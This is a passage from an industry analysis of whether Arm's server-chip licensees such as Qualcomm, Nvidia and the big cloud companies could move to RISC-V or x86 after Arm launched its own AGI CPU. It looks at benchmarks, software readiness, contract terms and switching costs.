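Grace finished the airflow simulation 8.5 times as fast as the SG2044. Grace had more than twice as many cores, but it was still 7.6 times as fast when each machine used 64. Its V2 core is a generation older than the Arm core in the AGI CPU, so the SG2044 is probably even further behind Arm's newest chips.

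The SG2044 does better on energy. At the power levels in the table, the simulation would use about 27 kilojoules on the SG2044, 17 on Grace and 45 on the Xeons. The SG2044 also generated text from a 20-billion-parameter language model faster than the Intel machine when both used 64 cores, at 17.4 tokens a second against 14.0. Grace reached 50.9. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so the SG2044's weaker cores matter less.

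Some of the difference comes from manufacturing. TSMC makes the SG2044 with a 12-nanometre process, several generations behind the one it uses for Grace, so a RISC-V chip made with a newer process should be faster and more efficient. The SG2044's cores are also simpler, with much narrower vector units. *Performance Evaluation of Fast Fourier Transforms on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* reports that a single SG2044 core is about 15% as fast as an AMD Zen 5 core on a common type of signal processing. The August study found much the same for the newer X100 core from SpacemiT, another Chinese company.

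These are scientific programs, and the gap might be smaller for a web server or database. Chinese companies report much better results for their newest designs. According to Huxiu, one processor encodes and decodes video at 90% of the speed of an x86 chip of the same generation and 96% of the speed of an Arm chip. The article doesn't make clear which chips the company used for comparison, so the independent measurements are stronger evidence.

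SiFive's own server, the BigSky, came out in August with 32 cores at 2 gigahertz. The AGI CPU has more than four times as many cores and normally runs them at 3.2 gigahertz. SiFive (2026) describes the BigSky as a machine for porting and testing software, available in limited quantities. Burke (2026) reports in *SiFive BigSky Ships the First RISC-V Server* that the company has published no performance, power or price figures for it. Also in August, *Porting and Benchmarking Chapel on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026) stated that no RISC-V machine comparable to current x86 and Arm servers was publicly available.

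### Is the software ready?

RISC-V software is further along than RISC-V chips. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has rebuilt about 30,000 packages for RVA23. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux run on SiFive's BigSky without special changes. Burke reports that about 95% of Debian's packages are available for RISC-V.

An available package may still have faults. Canonical has been testing on emulated RISC-V machines, which are so slow that it can fully test only about 3,000 packages, a tenth of the number it rebuilt. It needs real servers to test the rest, which is one reason SiFive is selling a server even though few people would buy it for its speed.

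Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, tried 26 standard test programs on a SpacemiT chip, including compilers, databases and scientific codes. All but one compiled and ran correctly. A company with its own source code could therefore expect to move most of it. But SPEC, which publishes these programs, chooses and adapts them to run on many kinds of machine, and old business software can be much harder to move.

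Tuning software takes longer than compiling it. On an Intel server, Lin and colleagues found that a newer version of the same compiler cut one program's running time by 58% and made another take 26% longer, though most programs changed little. Engineers have spent years finding and fixing such differences on Arm servers, and they would have to do much of that work again for RISC-V.

Data centres also need software to install operating systems, restart machines and report faults. Canonical's *Building a ‘fake’ RISC-V server to enable datacenter software* says most such programs have never been used with a RISC-V server. The company's engineers had to imitate one to begin adding RISC-V support to their own management software.

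Burke compares RISC-V servers today with Arm servers in about 2018. Arm says its share of new deployments at the largest cloud companies passed half in 2025, seven years later. At the same pace, RISC-V would get there in 2033, but it could go faster, because programmers who have made their code work on both x86 and Arm have removed many of the assumptions that tie it to one processor. However, cloud companies moved to Arm because it was cheaper to run than x86, and no one has yet shown that RISC-V can offer a similar saving over Arm.

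### Who is paying for RISC-V?

Qualcomm has made the clearest move of any Arm licensee. In December 2025 Qualcomm (2025) announced that it had bought Ventana, which designed RISC-V server cores, and that the team would complement its work on Oryon. Evertiq (2025) reported that Durga Malladi, a Qualcomm executive, spoke of delivering "industry-leading RISC-V based CPU technology across products". Hesperax, in *Qualcomm Snapdragon Thread* on the AnandTech forum, later quoted an earnings call in which the company said it had added a RISC-V data-centre CPU to its plans. Qualcomm intends to offer it alongside Oryon and doesn't seem to have given a date.

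Nvidia has invested in SiFive, which raised $400 million in April 2026. Nvidia is also adapting CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs, for RISC-V processors. A year ago it had no RVA23 chip. By August it had at least three in its laboratories, and CUDA was running on SiFive's BigSky. SiFive also plans to add Nvidia's fast CPU-to-GPU link to later products.

Nvidia benefits whenever another kind of CPU can supply data to its GPUs, so this investment is weak evidence that it wants to replace Arm in its own processors. The investment does give Nvidia a head start if it ever needs to do so.

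Chinese companies would have a reason to leave Arm even if it had never made a chip. American export rules limit which advanced chips they can buy, and Arm's technology is also under foreign control. Huxiu counts at least ten companies in mainland China that are trying to make RISC-V server chips, and one of the companies has delivered a 40-core processor.

Most of the competitive server products are still some way off. ServerNews' *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС* (2026) reports that the accelerator maker NextSilicon plans volume production of its RISC-V server processors in early 2028. SiFive says cloud companies are already running software on the BigSky but hasn't named them, and none has announced a RISC-V server chip of its own.

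### Going back to x86

Returning to x86 would be the quickest way to replace Arm processors for programs that still have an x86 version. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run many x86 servers, so they would not need new management software or skills. But they would have trouble getting enough chips during the current shortage, and customers who now rent Arm machines would have to move their programs back.

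Licensees that moved to x86 would also lose much of what they gained from Arm. Intel and AMD don't offer general licences to design x86 processors, so Amazon could not turn Graviton into an x86 chip. It could ask Intel or AMD for a modified processor, but it would then depend on a company that designs the whole chip, not just the core.

Nvidia made a deal of this kind with Intel in September 2025. Intel agreed to build x86 server processors to Nvidia's requirements, using Nvidia's own link to connect them to its GPUs. Nvidia also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and completed the share purchase that December. No finished server processor from the deal seems to have reached customers by early December 2026, and it is unclear when one will.

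The agreement gives Nvidia a way to serve customers who won't leave x86. Nvidia has kept expanding its own Arm products, and Martin reported that it is adding Vera to business servers that previously used x86 chips, so the agreement is not much of a retreat from Arm. But if Arm's terms became unacceptable, the Intel design could help Nvidia keep selling complete systems while it looked for a longer-term replacement.

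### What holds licensees in place

Google has moved 30% of its internal applications to its Arm-based Axion, according to Burke. It controls that software and could recompile it for another architecture. Cloud customers are harder to move because they control their own programs. Amazon can offer them a RISC-V machine at a lower price, as it did with Graviton, but it has to keep Arm servers running for customers who don't want to convert their software.

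Chips already in design would add several years to a licensee's move away from Arm. If a licensee decided to leave in early 2027, licensed a finished RISC-V core and needed two to three years to develop the chip, its first RISC-V servers could arrive between early 2029 and early 2030. If it designed the core as well, they would arrive between 2031 and 2033. Meanwhile, it would presumably release the Arm chips it had already started. An Arm server installed in 2029 and kept for five years would still need Arm software in 2034.

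The company would also have to pay for both the Arm and RISC-V designs during the switch. If it stopped work on the Arm design too early and the RISC-V chip turned out slow or late, it would have no competitive processor of its own to install.

Leaving Arm would be even harder for Qualcomm because of its phone chips. Android applications often contain code compiled for Arm, so Qualcomm would need cooperation from Google and thousands of software companies as well as its data-centre customers.

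### How long contracts protect licensees

Long contracts give licensees time to make these changes. While a licence lasts, Arm generally has to honour the agreed royalty rates and can't withdraw technology the licence covers. A licensee that dislikes the AGI CPU can therefore keep making chips on its existing terms.

Some of these contracts are long. Qualcomm's architecture licence reportedly runs to 2033, which would cover at least four years of C1000 sales if the chip arrives on time. Nvidia kept a 20-year Arm licence when its purchase of the company failed in 2022. If the term began when Nvidia signed the purchase agreement in 2020, the licence lasts until 2040.

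The contracts probably restrict Arm more than they keep licensees from leaving. A licensee pays royalties on the Arm chips it ships, so a company that moved to RISC-V would owe less as its Arm sales fell, though it might still owe fixed fees. Nothing public suggests that an Arm licence stops a company from also designing RISC-V chips, and Qualcomm openly does so.

The protection is weaker for technology that doesn't exist yet, as Qualcomm's dispute over the next version of the architecture shows. A long-term contract is also less reassuring when the two sides disagree about what it allows.

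### Before and after March 2026

Several of the moves that look like reactions to the AGI CPU came before it.

| Date | Move | Instruction set |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nvidia and Intel agree on custom server processors | x86 |
| December 2025 | Qualcomm buys Ventana | RISC-V |
| January 2026 | Nvidia and SiFive announce their partnership | RISC-V |
| By February 2026 | Qualcomm adds a second data-centre CPU to its plans | RISC-V |
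| **March 2026** | **Arm announces the AGI CPU** | **Arm** |
| April 2026 | SiFive raises $400 million, with Nvidia among the investors | RISC-V |
| June 2026 | Qualcomm announces the C1000 | Arm |
| July 2026 | Nvidia reveals the Rigel cores | Arm |
| August 2026 | SiFive introduces the BigSky | RISC-V |
| December 2026 | Nvidia offers Vera in more business servers | Arm |

SiFive must have begun work on the BigSky well before March, and had probably been talking to investors before then too. Licensees may have suspected Arm's plans, because Arm had disclosed in 2025 that it was exploring complete chips. But Qualcomm's lawsuit gave it a strong reason to buy Ventana anyway.

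The server processors that licensees have announced since March mostly use Arm's instruction set. Qualcomm (2026) announced the C1000 and multi-year agreements with data-centre customers. ServeTheHome reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the same event that Meta would use several generations of Qualcomm's processors. Meta tends to use several suppliers, so this is weak evidence that it has judged against Arm. But these products took years to design, so they aren't evidence of what licensees will choose for chips they start now.

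New licences would be better evidence, but the contracts are private and no major server-chip company seems to have announced a new one with Arm since March. Arm's accounts show no sign that licensees are leaving in large numbers. The annual value of its licence contracts is still rising, so new and larger contracts have more than made up for any that ended. But that total covers phones and other products as well as servers, and a large customer could renew while preparing to leave.

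### Will the AGI CPU push them towards RISC-V?

Electronic Specifier argues that Arm may be helping RISC-V by competing with its own customers. In its view, RISC-V only has to be good enough, open to everyone and free of legal and financial friction, even if it doesn't beat Arm in benchmarks.

That argument is persuasive for small, cheap chips. A controller in a household appliance runs one maker's software and doesn't need to be fast, so a few cents in royalties can matter. RISC-V is already common in such chips, with an estimated 20 billion cores in use by the end of 2025. It is still much smaller than Arm overall, since Arm's licensees now ship more than 10 billion chips every quarter. But an unhappy licensee could move its simplest products to RISC-V first.

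A RISC-V server chip would have to perform almost as well as an Arm chip to be worth switching to. Suppose the licensee in the earlier example, which makes 500,000 processors a year, pays Arm $175 million a year in royalties and fees. If its RISC-V chip were 10% slower, it would need about 55,600 more of them to do the same work. At a production cost of $3,000 each, the extra chips would cost $167 million, nearly all of what it saved by leaving Arm. It would also have to buy extra servers and memory for them, and pay for a RISC-V core.

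Cost alone is therefore unlikely to drive Amazon, Google or Microsoft away from Arm this decade. Fear of losing access to Arm's best technology is a stronger reason to leave, and Arm's entry into chips has made that fear more reasonable. A team of 400 engineers working on an alternative would cost about $100 million a year, which any of the three could easily afford as insurance. Even before any chips shipped, the work could help the company get better terms from Arm at its next renewal.

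If one of them puts RISC-V into production, it may well start with the processors that manage its own AI accelerators. It controls nearly all the software on those machines, so it wouldn't have to persuade any cloud customers to move. Burke is watching for a large cloud company to name a server chip based on SiFive's designs by August 2027.
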